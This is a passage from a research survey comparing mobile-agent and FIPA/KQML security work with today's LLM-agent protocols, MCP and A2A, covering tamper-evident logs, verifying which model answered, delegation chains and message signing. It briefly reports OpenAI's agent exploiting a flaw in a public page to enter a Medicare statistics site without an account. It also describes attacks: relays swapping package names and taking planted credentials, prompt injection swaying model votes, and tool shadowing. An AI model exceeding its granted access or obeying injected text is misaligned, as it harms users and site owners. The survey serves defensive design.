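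The company that operates the runtime can shorten the chain without an accomplice. Because it holds the whole record, it can discard everything after an earlier entry and call the remaining tools again. Honest tool servers will sign the new entries. One remedy, based on the scheme that reports an agent's route to its home host, is for each tool server to send a hash of its entry to an independent log as soon as it signs. If the company then discards an entry, the log will contain a hash that matches nothing in the record.

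Such a log also protects the record from the agent. A coding agent with shell access may be able to edit a log file on its own machine, but it cannot change hashes already stored on another machine.

Signatures do not show that a result is true or harmless. If a web page contains a prompt injection, the site's signature proves only where the injection came from.

### Re-running a language model

Vigna's method works well for the runtime, which is an ordinary program. An auditor can rerun it with the model's recorded replies as inputs and check that it makes the same tool calls. A call that does not follow from any reply shows that someone interfered. The log is also much shorter than a mobile agent's, because it needs to contain only the inputs.

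Checking the model's replies is harder. Models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs give different answers. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the answers may still differ. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may change the order depending on how busy it is.

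In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to keep the order of operations fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

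An auditor can also tolerate small differences. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The auditor feeds the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have made nearly the same choice, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the comparison. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because a model can process existing text in parallel. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected a provider that had compressed its model to 4 bits per weight.

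### Proving which model answered

A provider has a motive to substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer pays for. It can also save money by compressing the advertised model, which may make the answers slightly worse.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its answer. An auditor runs the same text through the advertised model and checks whether the internal values match the fingerprint, within a margin for rounding. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the values themselves would take 262 kilobytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the paper's tests, this check detected every change of model, prompt or precision, without false alarms, even when the auditor used different hardware.

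*TOPLOC* and *DiFR* both require an auditor who has the model's weights. This is simple for open-weight models, but the provider of a secret model would have to let a trusted auditor use it. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated such a proof, smaller than 200 kilobytes, for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent that calls its model 50 times would need more than 12 hours of proving. A trusted execution environment can confirm which model ran far more quickly, if the customer trusts the hardware.

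Most customers get neither a fingerprint nor a proof, so they can only study the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) repeatedly sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. They applied it to 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

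A difference does not prove fraud, since a service may have compressed the model openly or used software with a bug. A dishonest provider can also make the test much less effective. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined providers that substitute another model for only some requests, or that recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. They found that tests based only on the text of the answers worked poorly against these tactics. Farmer and colleagues had expected tests for dishonest hosts to have the same weakness.

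Model substitution seems common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and examined three in detail. In about 46% of the tests meant to identify a model from its answers, the service did not match the model it advertised. Three services are a small sample, but the result is also a reason for caution about the papers that relied on them.

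### Relays that change the answer

A relay that changes tool calls can do more damage than a provider that saves money. If a model writes a command to install a well-known software package, the relay can replace the package's name with that of a malicious one. The user sees a plausible command, while the provider's own records contain the correct one that the model wrote.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones from public communities. The researchers sent requests through them, checked the replies for changes, and planted their own credentials to see whether anyone would use them. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen relays touched the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

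Nine relays out of 428 is about 2%, but this is probably a minimum. Two relays used triggers to avoid detection, so others may have passed the test only because it never triggered their attacks. The sample is also weak evidence about large, established relays, since most of it came from free services.

The old remedy would work well here. The provider could sign each reply together with a hash of the request and the name of the model, and the runtime could check the signature before carrying out any tool call. A relay could then neither change the reply nor pass off another provider's model as this provider's. *Your Agent Is Mine* found that no provider enforced such a check. Many relays convert requests and replies between different providers' formats, which would break a signature on the original text, so they would have to pass on the signed original as well. The provider could still substitute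 a model and sign the result.

### Votes among models

Without signatures, a user can check for tampering by comparing answers from several sources. If three unrelated relays offer the same open-weight model and only one returns a command to install an unknown package, the runtime can reject that command. It should compare the proposed actions rather than the text, since untampered answers will also differ in wording. The user pays for three answers instead of one. As with mobile agents, only one copy should carry out the action.

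Voting is less effective against the models' own mistakes. If three models each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, at least two will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model. Three copies of one model are probably close to the second case.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

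An attacker can use prompt injection to produce the same agreement deliberately. When copies of a mobile agent took different routes, some might avoid the malicious host, but three models that read the same web page all receive the planted text. If it misleads two of them, the attacker wins the vote.

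## How does an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

When the flight-search agent arrives at American Airlines, the server has to decide what the agent may do, which depends partly on whose agent it is. *Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) lists four possible answers: the agent's developer, the signer of its code, its sender, and the host it visited last. In the flight search, these could be the travel agency, a security firm that reviewed the agency's code, the customer, and United Airlines.

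A host has a different reason to identify each party, since the customer will pay for the seats, the agency and the security firm are responsible for the code, and United could have changed the fares. Vigna thought it unclear which identities a host should authenticate, and expected any model that combined them to be so complex that administrators would make mistakes setting it up. A host that deals with 20 developers, 500 customers and 10 other hosts faces 100,000 combinations.

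### What signatures establish

Signatures by the author and the sender show who wrote an agent, who sent it and with which instructions. But the signatures don't cover the part of the agent's state that changes, and those changes can turn a harmless agent into a harmful one.

Farmer and colleagues give an example from a system they were designing to detect break-ins. A trusted machine sends an agent to a suspect machine to return with a list of the programs running there. The agent stores both machines' addresses in its state. An intruder on the suspect machine can swap the addresses, reset the program counter and send the agent back. The agent then lists the programs on the trusted machine and delivers that list to the intruder, and the signature on its code is still valid. Vigna calls this brainwashing and notes that the blame falls on one of the agent's original identities.

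Farmer and colleagues proposed state appraisal as a defence. The agent's author writes a test of the agent's state and signs it together with the code, and every host runs the test before starting the agent. A test for the agent above could reject any state where the delivery address isn't the sender's. But the author has to write a new test for each kind of agent, and a test can only catch problems its author thought of. For example, it would miss a fare that a rival had raised by $50, because the new fare would look like any other.

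Signatures also cannot distinguish an agent from its clone. The clone has to carry the same signed code and data as the original, because neither has the private keys needed to sign anything new. They can differ only in their unsigned state, which any host can rewrite. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy one ticket, and a malicious host copies the agent. If the original and the clone go to different airlines, each will present valid authority to buy one ticket. The customer could give the agent a serial number, but the airlines would then need a shared list of used numbers. Giving each agent its own private key would not help, because the host could copy the key too.

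For messages between agents, Farmer and colleagues therefore preferred to rely on the hosts. Two hosts that trusted each other could set up an encrypted connection, and each would state which of its agents was sending or receiving.

### Names and directories on FIPA platforms

FIPA agents mostly stayed in one place, so they could have kept private keys more safely than mobile agents could. But in 2000 Poslad and Calisti pointed out that the standards did not require authentication. The Agent Management System was not required to check who was registering a name, so one agent could masquerade as another. For example, if a payment agent crashed and took a minute to restart, an impostor could register under its name before it came back and receive its messages.

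The Directory Facilitator was no stricter. It let any agent on the platform advertise services, with no limit on the number or length of descriptions, so a malicious agent could fill the directory's storage and slow down searches. If several agents offered the same service, the directory could favour one, such as the first to register. Because anyone could read the entries, the directory was unsuitable for companies that wanted to deal only with known partners. Only the agent that had filed an entry could change it, but this rule offered little protection because another agent could take over that agent's name.

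Poslad and Calisti wanted directories to authenticate agents before accepting any changes, and agents to authenticate the directories. The second check matters because a false directory can send every customer to an impostor without taking over anyone's name.

### Credentials and delegation

In open systems, agents receive requests from strangers, and knowing a stranger's true name does not help an agent decide whether to serve it. Kagal, Finin and Joshi (2002), in *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, therefore based the decision on credentials, which are signed statements about an agent's properties, such as its membership in an organisation. Each agent or platform had a policy that listed the credentials it required for each right.

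In an adapted version of FIPA's platform, an agent that wants to register signs its request and attaches a certificate. If the certificate satisfies the policy, the Agent Management System encrypts a random number under the agent's public key and sends it to the address the agent gave. The agent has to decrypt the number and send it back, so an impostor who knows only a crashed agent's name will fail. The system then issues a short-lived certificate that lists the agent's rights on the platform. How long it lasts depends on how much the platform trusts the agent. Agents can also hide their directory entries or show them only to agents with certain credentials.

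A delegation is a credential with which one party passes a right to another. In the Maryland design, it states the right and the period for which it is valid. It can also restrict who may receive the right, who may use it, and whom they may pass it to. Anyone can write a delegation, but a service accepts it only if the writer had the authority to make it.

Suppose Maya's employer lets her book flights on its account. She asks her assistant agent to arrange a trip to Rome, and the assistant leaves the booking to a sub-agent:

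| Delegation | Flights | Price limit | Expires | May pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer to Maya | Any | $2,000 | End of the year | Yes |
| Maya to her assistant | To Rome | $600 | Friday | Yes, to the employer's other agents |
| Assistant to sub-agent | To Rome on 7 June | $400 | 6 p.m. today | No |

The sub-agent signs its booking request and attaches all three delegations. The airline account's service starts with the employer, whose public key it has, and checks that the recipient of each delegation signed the next one and had permission to do so. It then checks the request against every limit in the chain. If Rᵢ is the set of bookings that delegation *i* allows, the sub-agent may make only those in R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃. The highest price allowed is therefore min($2,000, $600, $400) = $400. If the assistant had written $900 in the last delegation, the sub-agent could still have spent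 no more than $600.

If Maya withdraws her delegation, the sub-agent loses its right too, because the researchers' default policy invalidates everything in the chain after a broken link. But someone has to tell the service that she has withdrawn it. Vigil, an earlier system from the same group, made permissions expire quickly and rechecked the chain each time, so a withdrawn right soon stopped working everywhere.

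Long chains of delegations were awkward to store, so the researchers considered two alternatives. Agents could send every delegation to a central service, but that service might be unreachable. They could also publish their delegations on web pages, each pointing to the previous one.

The last column of the table is harder to enforce than the others. Kagal and colleagues describe a scheme by Yuh-Jong Hu in which agents could pass on every right, because Hu had no fail-proof way to prevent it. A sub-agent that may not delegate can still lend another agent its private key or make bookings at that agent's request. Sub-agents can also exceed a price limit together. If Maya allows $600 and the assistant gives three sub-agents $400 each, they can spend $1,200. To prevent this, the service has to check each booking and keep a running total of spending under Maya's delegation.

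### Access tokens under MCP

A language-model agent can keep its keys in its runtime, which avoids the mobile agent's problem of having to carry keys to untrusted hosts. The user has to trust the runtime's operator with the keys, but not the servers the agent contacts.

MCP's rules for remote servers use OAuth, a widely used standard with which people let a program into their accounts without giving it their passwords. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

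1. The agent's MCP client contacts a server without a token. The server refuses, and names the authorisation server to ask and often the permissions needed, called scopes, such as "files:read".
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the client a code through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
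4. The client attaches the token to every request.

A thief who intercepts the code in the third step cannot exchange it for a token without a secret that the client generated before opening the browser. The client at first sends only a hash of the secret, then reveals the secret itself when it requests the token.

Each token is valid for one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Suppose a user connects an agent to a notes server and a calendar server. If both accepted the same token, a malicious notes server could use it to read the calendar. The client therefore names the intended server when it requests a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the notes server needs data from elsewhere, it has to get a separate token.

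This restricts where a token works, but the agent's permissions can still grow during a task. If a request needs a scope the token lacks, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token with that scope and all the earlier ones, which spares the user repeated requests for the same permission. But an agent that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the evening, after it has read dozens of web pages.

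The July version of MCP added six refinements to these rules. One protects clients that use several authorisation servers, since a malicious server might trick a client into handing over an authorisation code from an honest server. If a response names an issuer, the client must now compare it with the issuer it expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none of the six introduced a fundamentally new concept.

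Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and these rules do not apply to a server that runs as a local process, which takes its credentials from its environment. The rules also do not establish who the agent is. A client can identify itself with a web address where the authorisation server finds a description of it. But a program on the user's machine often receives its authorisation code at a local address, and a malicious program there can present another program's identity and collect the code. This closely resembles taking a crashed agent's name on a FIPA platform. The authorisation server has to show the user where the code is going, but this helps only if the user notices.

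*MCP’s Auth Hardening*, from Tigera, which sells network security, points out that the MCP specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit. MCP can establish that Maya allowed a particular application to read her files, but it has no standard way to establish that her assistant passed the job to a sub-agent.

### Agent Cards and their signatures

In A2A, an Agent Card describes an agent to its clients. Fetching the card over an encrypted web connection confirms which domain it came from. A signature is useful when the card arrives by another route, such as a public directory. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the signature as an optional field.

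The same card can be written in several ways, each with a different hash. For example, one copy may list the agent's name before its version, and another may list the version first. The publisher therefore puts the fields in a standard order and removes unnecessary spaces before signing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client then formats the card the same way, fetches the public key from an address given with the signature, and uses the key to check the card.

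A forger can follow this procedure too, by signing a false card and giving the address of their own key. So the client needs a list of publishers it accepts and a reliable way to get their keys. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves the operator to set this policy and to decide what to do when a publisher withdraws a key. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists validating Agent Cards at scale as an open question.

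Some servers sign their cards while running. In the agent framework AG2, a server can adapt its card to each request and sign the new version, according to AG2's *Card signing*. An attacker who takes over such a server can probably get false cards signed.

An A2A agent card identifies only the agent that offers a service. The agent requesting the service must authenticate separately, and ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol* quotes the rule that servers must check the credentials on every request. FIPA's standards had no such requirement.

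Like earlier agent directories, A2A's can reveal too much. According to a February 2026 proposal to the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Agent Cards expose all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. A2A allows a second, extended card for clients that have logged in, much as Kagal and colleagues let agents show directory entries only to those with the right credentials. But the operator has to decide what to leave off the public card.

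### Agents as workloads

Many companies already issue identities to workloads, the programs running on their servers. One framework for this is SPIFFE. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks the properties of a running program and the machine it runs on, then issues a short-lived certificate. The program can get a new certificate whenever it needs one, so nobody has to store a permanent password in its files.

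The July 2026 version of an IETF draft extends this to agents by treating each one as a workload with its own identifier and credentials, to which a user delegates authority. Services identify both the agent and the user and record both in their logs. According to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under another name.

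OAuth already has a way to put both parties into one token. Under RFC 8693, a standard from 2020, the assistant can exchange Maya's token for one that names her as the subject and the assistant as the actor. If the assistant passes the job on, the next token can name the sub-agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. The service that receives this token must consider only Maya and the sub-agent when it decides on access, and the earlier actor is listed only for information. The service relies on the authorisation server to have narrowed the rights each time it issued a token, whereas in the Maryland design the service checked every delegation.

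The usual scopes are also too coarse to narrow an agent's rights very far. A scope such as "payments" does not specify how much the agent may pay, or to whom. *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST (not the General Magic retrospective of the same title), recommends newer OAuth extensions that allow finer limits. With Rich Authorization Requests, for example, the agent could ask for permission to pay one airline up to $400. The post also recommends tokens that are tied to a private key. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary access token can use it, but the runtime must sign each request that uses a key-bound token, so a stolen one is useless without the key.

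In *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) proposes that the agent should never see the underlying token, and that withdrawing a right should immediately cancel everything delegated from it. Cancelling delegated rights this way was the default policy at Maryland in 2002.

Clones are still a problem, though for a different reason. SPIFFE can treat several running copies of a program as one workload with one identity. This makes sense for identical web servers, since it does not matter which one answers a request. But two copies of a language-model agent may behave very differently if one has just read a malicious web page. An operator can give each copy its own identity, but a copy can still change its behavior during a task without changing its certificate.

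NIST has not settled how to define an agent's identity. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The project's first phase will cover agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Mobile-agent hosts usually received external agents of this kind, which remain the harder case.

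Many users currently avoid this question by giving an agent their passwords or running it under their own account. The agent can then do everything they can, and websites will record its actions as theirs. Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer agents especially difficult because a company may not be able to tell a customer from the customer's agent. They expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

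### Known agents that misbehave

A service may be able to verify which agent is calling and who authorised it, but not predict what the agent will do with its access. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. Most systems check an agent when it logs in and then leave its permissions unchanged, even if something it reads later makes it less trustworthy.

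Shi and colleagues prove that no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. For any program M, someone could build an agent that runs M and tries to delete the system's files if M finishes. A method that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. The runtime can still refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, so the result matters less than it may seem. The email example is more troubling because the agent's permissions allow both uses.

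One proposed remedy is to let an agent's authority vary with the situation. The system scores its trust in the agent's information and in its intentions, multiplies the two scores, and divides the product by the risk of the action. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.8 and the risk is 0.2, the result is 2. A high result lets the agent proceed, a middling one requires the user's approval, and a low one blocks the action. This would at least restrict an agent more after it reads an unknown website. But the scores are hard to assign, especially for intentions, and a wrong score could let a harmful action through.

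A user who approves fifty harmless requests a day will probably not read the next one carefully. Fisher and Galluzzo compare asking for approval more often to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one out of habit.

Credentials matter only if an agent has to present them. OpenAI's agent used a flaw in a public page to get into the Medicare statistics site without an account, so a better agent identity system would not have kept it out.

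## How were messages between agents protected, and why did FIPA's security standard lapse?

Once two agents have checked each other's credentials, they still have to protect their messages. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 10 chairs from a supplier's agent. A rival may want to read the order. Someone who can tamper with network traffic may change the 10 to 90, or record the order and send it again a week later. The company may also deny placing the order.

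Agent researchers disagreed about whether the agents' language should deal with these threats, or whether the network software beneath it could do so alone.

### Security fields in KQML

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came before FIPA's agent communication language (ACL) and had a similar format of performatives and labelled fields. Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu proposed new fields and performatives for security in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language*. They had presented a version of the design at a workshop in December 1995.

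The designers of KQML's security scheme accepted that the transport, such as email or the web, would provide some of the protection. But they did not want security to depend on any particular connection, because KQML messages could travel over several kinds of transport and one message could contain another. They also wanted agents to be able to reason about security, for example when deciding whom to deal with. Their draft includes a note on "lazy authentication", in which an agent asks for proof of identity only when it needs it. This fits poorly with the rest of the design, because every secure message carries its own proof and the receiver cannot challenge the sender afterwards.

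Each agent has a long-term master key, and two agents can also agree on a session key that they change often. The keys can be secret keys that both agents share, or public and private key pairs. With shared keys, every pair of agents needs its own, because if a larger group shared one key, any member could impersonate the others. A community of *n* agents therefore needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 4,950 for 100 agents. With public-key cryptography, 100 key pairs are enough.

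The main additions to the language were:

- **:auth-digest**, a hash of the message that the sender encrypts with its key. If this is a private key, the result is a digital signature.
- **:auth-msg-id**, which holds the message's own identifier and, in encrypted form, the identifier of the sender's next message.
- **:auth-key**, which tells the receiver which key the sender used.
- **auth-private**, a performative for a message whose content is another, encrypted message.

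Finin and colleagues left the choice of algorithms open. This was prudent, because one of the hash functions they suggested was MD5, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash.

An agent without cryptographic software could ask another agent for help. For example, an agent called Leia receives messages from an agent called Skywalker and forwards them to a third agent, R2D2, for checking. R2D2 has to know the key that Leia uses with Skywalker, so a malicious R2D2 could approve forged messages.

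### One order under attack

Suppose the purchasing agent has a private key and sends its order in this slightly simplified form:

```
auth-private
  :sender       purchasing-agent
  :receiver     supplier-agent
  :auth-key     (master key)
  :auth-digest  (signed hash)
  :auth-msg-id  (7316, encrypted next identifier)
  :content      (encrypted order for 10 chairs)
```

"auth-private" hides the order from an eavesdropper, but the sender and receiver fields are readable, so the eavesdropper can still see who is writing to whom and when.

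Encryption alone does not prevent alteration. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. In the standard character code, "1" is 00110001 and "9" is 00111001, so an attacker who knows where the quantity is could change 10 chairs to 90 by flipping one bit. The supplier's agent can detect the change by hashing what it received and comparing the result with the signed hash in the :auth-digest field. The attacker cannot sign a new hash without the purchasing agent's private key.

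A recorded copy of the order would pass both of these checks because nothing in it has changed, but the :auth-msg-id field stops it. After accepting message 7316, the supplier's agent next expects the identifier encrypted inside that message, so it rejects a second 7316. The digest also protects the identifier, so an attacker cannot move a valid one to another message. Finin and colleagues ruled out rejecting messages with old timestamps because they did not want to rely on every agent's clock showing the same time.

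For this protection, the two agents must first exchange a random challenge, which proves the sender's identity, and agree on the first identifier. The sender therefore has to know the receiver in advance. If a directory agent chooses the receiver, the sender can use only the basic version of the design, which has no defence against replay.

If the purchasing agent repudiates an order, the supplier can show the signature to a court, since only that agent's private key could have produced it. A shared key would not be enough, because the supplier also has it and could have written the order itself. Agents that switch to a shared session key to save computing time therefore lose this proof.

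Finin and colleagues also wanted to stop agents from denying receipt of a message, but their message fields prove only who wrote it. The supplier can still deny receiving the order unless its agent signs a reply. The company can also claim that a thief stole its key before the order was sent, and only a trustworthy record of the time could settle that.

### FIPA 98 Part 10

FIPA (1998) took a different approach in the *Agent Security Management Specification*, Part 10 of that year's standards. A purchasing agent would write ":confidentiality high" and ":integrity high" on the envelope, and the platform's message transport would choose and apply the protection. This kept agents simple, but they had to trust the platform. Poslad and Calisti point out that platforms would also need a common vocabulary for security terms. Without one, two platforms might interpret "high" differently.

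Part 10 added an Agent Platform Security Manager, which maintained the platform's security policies. The Agent Management System, the platform's white pages, authenticated agents with public and private keys. An agent that offered a service could use the Directory Facilitator to list the encryption it supported, along with certificates for itself and its human owner.

Poslad and Calisti found several weaknesses in this design. Both the Agent Management System and the agent stored the agent's keys, so a thief could steal them from either. This also weakens proof of origin, since whoever controls the management system could sign an order in the agent's name. Authentication relied entirely on public keys, so the platform needed certificate authorities to vouch for them, and those authorities had their own weaknesses. Part 10 did not specify how to manage the keys for some of the confidentiality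 mechanisms.

By 2000, no one had reported using the model in a FIPA-based system. Part 10 had depended on the agent management system for authentication, but FIPA replaced its 1998 agent management standard with one that did not mention security. FIPA lists two versions of Part 10, from August 2000 and August 2001. Both are obsolete and have no successor.

### The case for leaving security out

Poslad and Calisti collected the reasons people gave for the missing standard. One was that only security experts could build secure systems, so agent developers should not try. Poslad and Calisti agreed that developers should draw on existing expertise, such as network security, but this is a reason to reuse good tools, not to go without a standard.

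Others argued that the infrastructure around the platform should handle security, and that agents had no need to discuss it. Poslad and Calisti replied that encrypting every message took a lot of computing power and that some partners might not support it. With information about the available protection, an agent could decide which transactions needed it and report a breach more accurately. The objection about computing power is much weaker now, since encryption takes little enough for websites to use it by default. Reporting breaches is still a good reason to give an agent's runtime information about how a message was protected.

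A third argument was that no single security architecture could suit every application. Poslad and Calisti instead proposed minimum security requirements for all platforms, with authentication between agents and directories and a private channel for messages when needed. They suggested using the Secure Socket Layer, which already protected web connections.

Finally, many agent systems ran inside one company, where the agents cooperated and did not need much security. Poslad and Calisti accepted that a private network might be safe enough for such agents, but they did not think agents trading over the internet could assume the same. This lack of demand probably best explains why Part 10 lapsed, but the standard's gaps may also have put off the few developers who needed security.

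### Later repairs

FIPA's next message format had only one field for security, an optional envelope entry called "encrypted". It named the encryption software and sometimes included a hint about which key to use. *Securing FIPA agent communication* (Borselius and Mitchell, 2003) pointed out that the format gave receivers no way to check who had sent a message or whether it had been changed. The main FIPA platforms of the time, including JADE and FIPA-OS, did not support even the "encrypted" field.

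Their remedy was OpenPGP, an existing standard for signing and encrypting email. An agent could sign and encrypt its whole ACL message and put the result in an ordinary FIPA envelope. The FIPA standard would not have to change, as long as the receiving agent could recognise an OpenPGP message.

Borselius and Mitchell also wanted platforms to be able to encrypt and sign messages for agents, so that agents could stay small. The purchasing agent would tell its platform which key and algorithm to use to encrypt the order. The supplier's platform would tell the supplier's agent how the order had been encrypted and how thoroughly it had checked the signature. But a platform that signs for an agent needs access to a key, and a malicious platform could sign orders the agent never wrote. Borselius and Mitchell let each agent choose whether to hold its own key. They did not address repudiation, because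 preventing it would also require timestamps and a third party to settle disputes.

Vlcek and Zach's *Considerations on Secure FIPA Compliant Agent Architecture* (2002) included such a third party. Their Transaction Fairness Service would mediate transactions and arbitrate if an agent denied a deal or failed to meet its obligations. Their messages had a readable envelope so that older agents could forward them, and receivers could check that nobody had altered the envelope.

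Nonces, values that each agent makes up for one conversation, prevented attackers from replaying recorded messages. Suppose two agents share a secret key. The first sends the number 41, encrypted. The second adds one and returns 42 with its own number, 97, also encrypted. The first replies with 98. Each has now shown that it can decrypt the other's number, and a recording of the exchange will not work next time because the numbers will be different.

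The public-key version looks weaker. The first agent sends a nonce with some signed data, and the second accepts its identity immediately, without contributing a nonce of its own. Unless the signed data contains something new, such as the time, an attacker could record the message and reuse it.

Work on security managers also continued after Part 10 lapsed. Torrellas and Sheremetov (2003), in *An authentication protocol for agent platform security manager*, designed one for the Component Agent Platform. JADE later gained a security add-on, JADE-S. With it, users logged in before starting agents, and a policy file limited what those agents could do. An agent could also ask the platform to sign or encrypt a message, a division of work much like Part 10's. The protection covered the whole ACL message, and the signature was placed in the envelope.

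### Messages under A2A and MCP

The current protocols leave most message security to the transport, an approach Finin and colleagues had argued against. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists relying on standard web security as a goal. In practice this means HTTPS, which encrypts each connection and detects changes to the data sent over it. Poslad and Calisti had recommended the Secure Socket Layer, and HTTPS uses its successor.

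A2A's rules are fairly close to the minimum they proposed. ai-era.pages.dev quotes a requirement that production systems use HTTPS, although clients only "should" check the server's certificate. A client that skips this check may have an encrypted connection to an impostor. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* adds that an agent can now declare support for mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

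MCP requires less. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections to remote servers, recommends authentication but does not require it. MCP's optional authorisation rules require HTTPS for the authorisation server. Servers must also check which website a browser's request comes from, because otherwise a malicious site could point its own domain name at the user's machine and send commands to an MCP server running there.

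HTTPS protects a message only as far as the other end of the connection. If the purchasing agent sends its order to a broker's agent, which passes it on to the supplier, the broker has the order in plain text, just as a relay has a model's replies. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that A2A carries the caller's identity in the web request rather than in the message. The supplier therefore sees the broker's credentials and has to trust the broker about what the company ordered. If the order has been changed to 90 chairs when it arrives, the message contains no proof of who changed it.

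| Threat | KQML with message identifiers | OpenPGP in a FIPA message | HTTPS under A2A or MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | "auth-private" | Encryption | Encryption of each connection |
| Alteration | :auth-digest | Signature | Integrity check on each connection |
| Replay | :auth-msg-id | The receiver has to keep track of past messages | Stops outsiders, but a relay can send a message again |
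| Repudiation | :auth-digest, if made with a private key | Signature | No lasting proof |
| Alteration by a relay | The original signature exposes it | The original signature exposes it | No protection |

A broker that uses a language model may also change an order by accident. It might shorten "10 chairs, if they can arrive by Friday" to "10 chairs". A signature on the original order cannot verify a paraphrase, but the purchasing agent's runtime could sign the order as structured data, and the broker could forward the signed data unchanged alongside its own message. A2A messages can carry structured data, so two companies could agree to do this without changing the protocol, much as Borselius and Mitchell put OpenPGP inside FIPA's envelopes.

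MCP clients must copy the name of the requested tool from the body of a request into its headers, so that relays such as gateways can route the request without reading the body. A server can also mark some of a tool's arguments for copying. These headers resemble Vlcek and Zach's readable envelope. A server that processes the body must reject a request if the copied values don't match the body, since a gateway might otherwise approve one tool while the server runs another. This check does not stop a malicious gateway, which can change both the headers and the body.

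MCP's request identifiers serve a different purpose from KQML's. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version no longer redelivers lost messages, so a client that loses its connection has to resend its request with a new identifier. If the supplier already processed the order and only the reply was lost, the second request looks like a new order, and the company may get 20 chairs. The client can avoid this by including an order number in the tool's arguments, provided the server checks for duplicates.

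A2A's push notifications have a related weakness. An agent uses them to report progress on a long task to a web address that the client supplies. The client can optionally ask the agent to include a token or other credentials. Without them, anyone who finds the address might be able to send a false report that the chairs have shipped. A careful client would treat the notification only as a signal to fetch the task's status from the supplier's agent over its own connection.

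Anbiaee and colleagues found further problems that encryption does not solve. A2A sets no strict limit on how long access tokens last, so a stolen token may remain usable for a long time. MCP recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them. The paper also describes "shadowing", in which an attacker already in the communication path replaces a legitimate tool's results.

In another of their scenarios, a bank's assistant connects to two MCP servers that offer payment tools with the same name. One belongs to the approved payment company and the other to an attacker. MCP has no standard way to bind a tool's name cryptographically to its provider, so the assistant may choose the wrong one. If it does, HTTPS protects the payment request on its way to the attacker, whose tool replies that the payment is approved.

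### Signed messages that mislead

Signatures and encryption cannot ensure that a message is true. FIPA defined its performatives assuming that agents were truthful, but Poslad and Calisti thought FIPA could not, and should not, stop agents from being "economical with the truth". They wanted encryption, integrity checks and signatures to limit the harm malicious agents could do.

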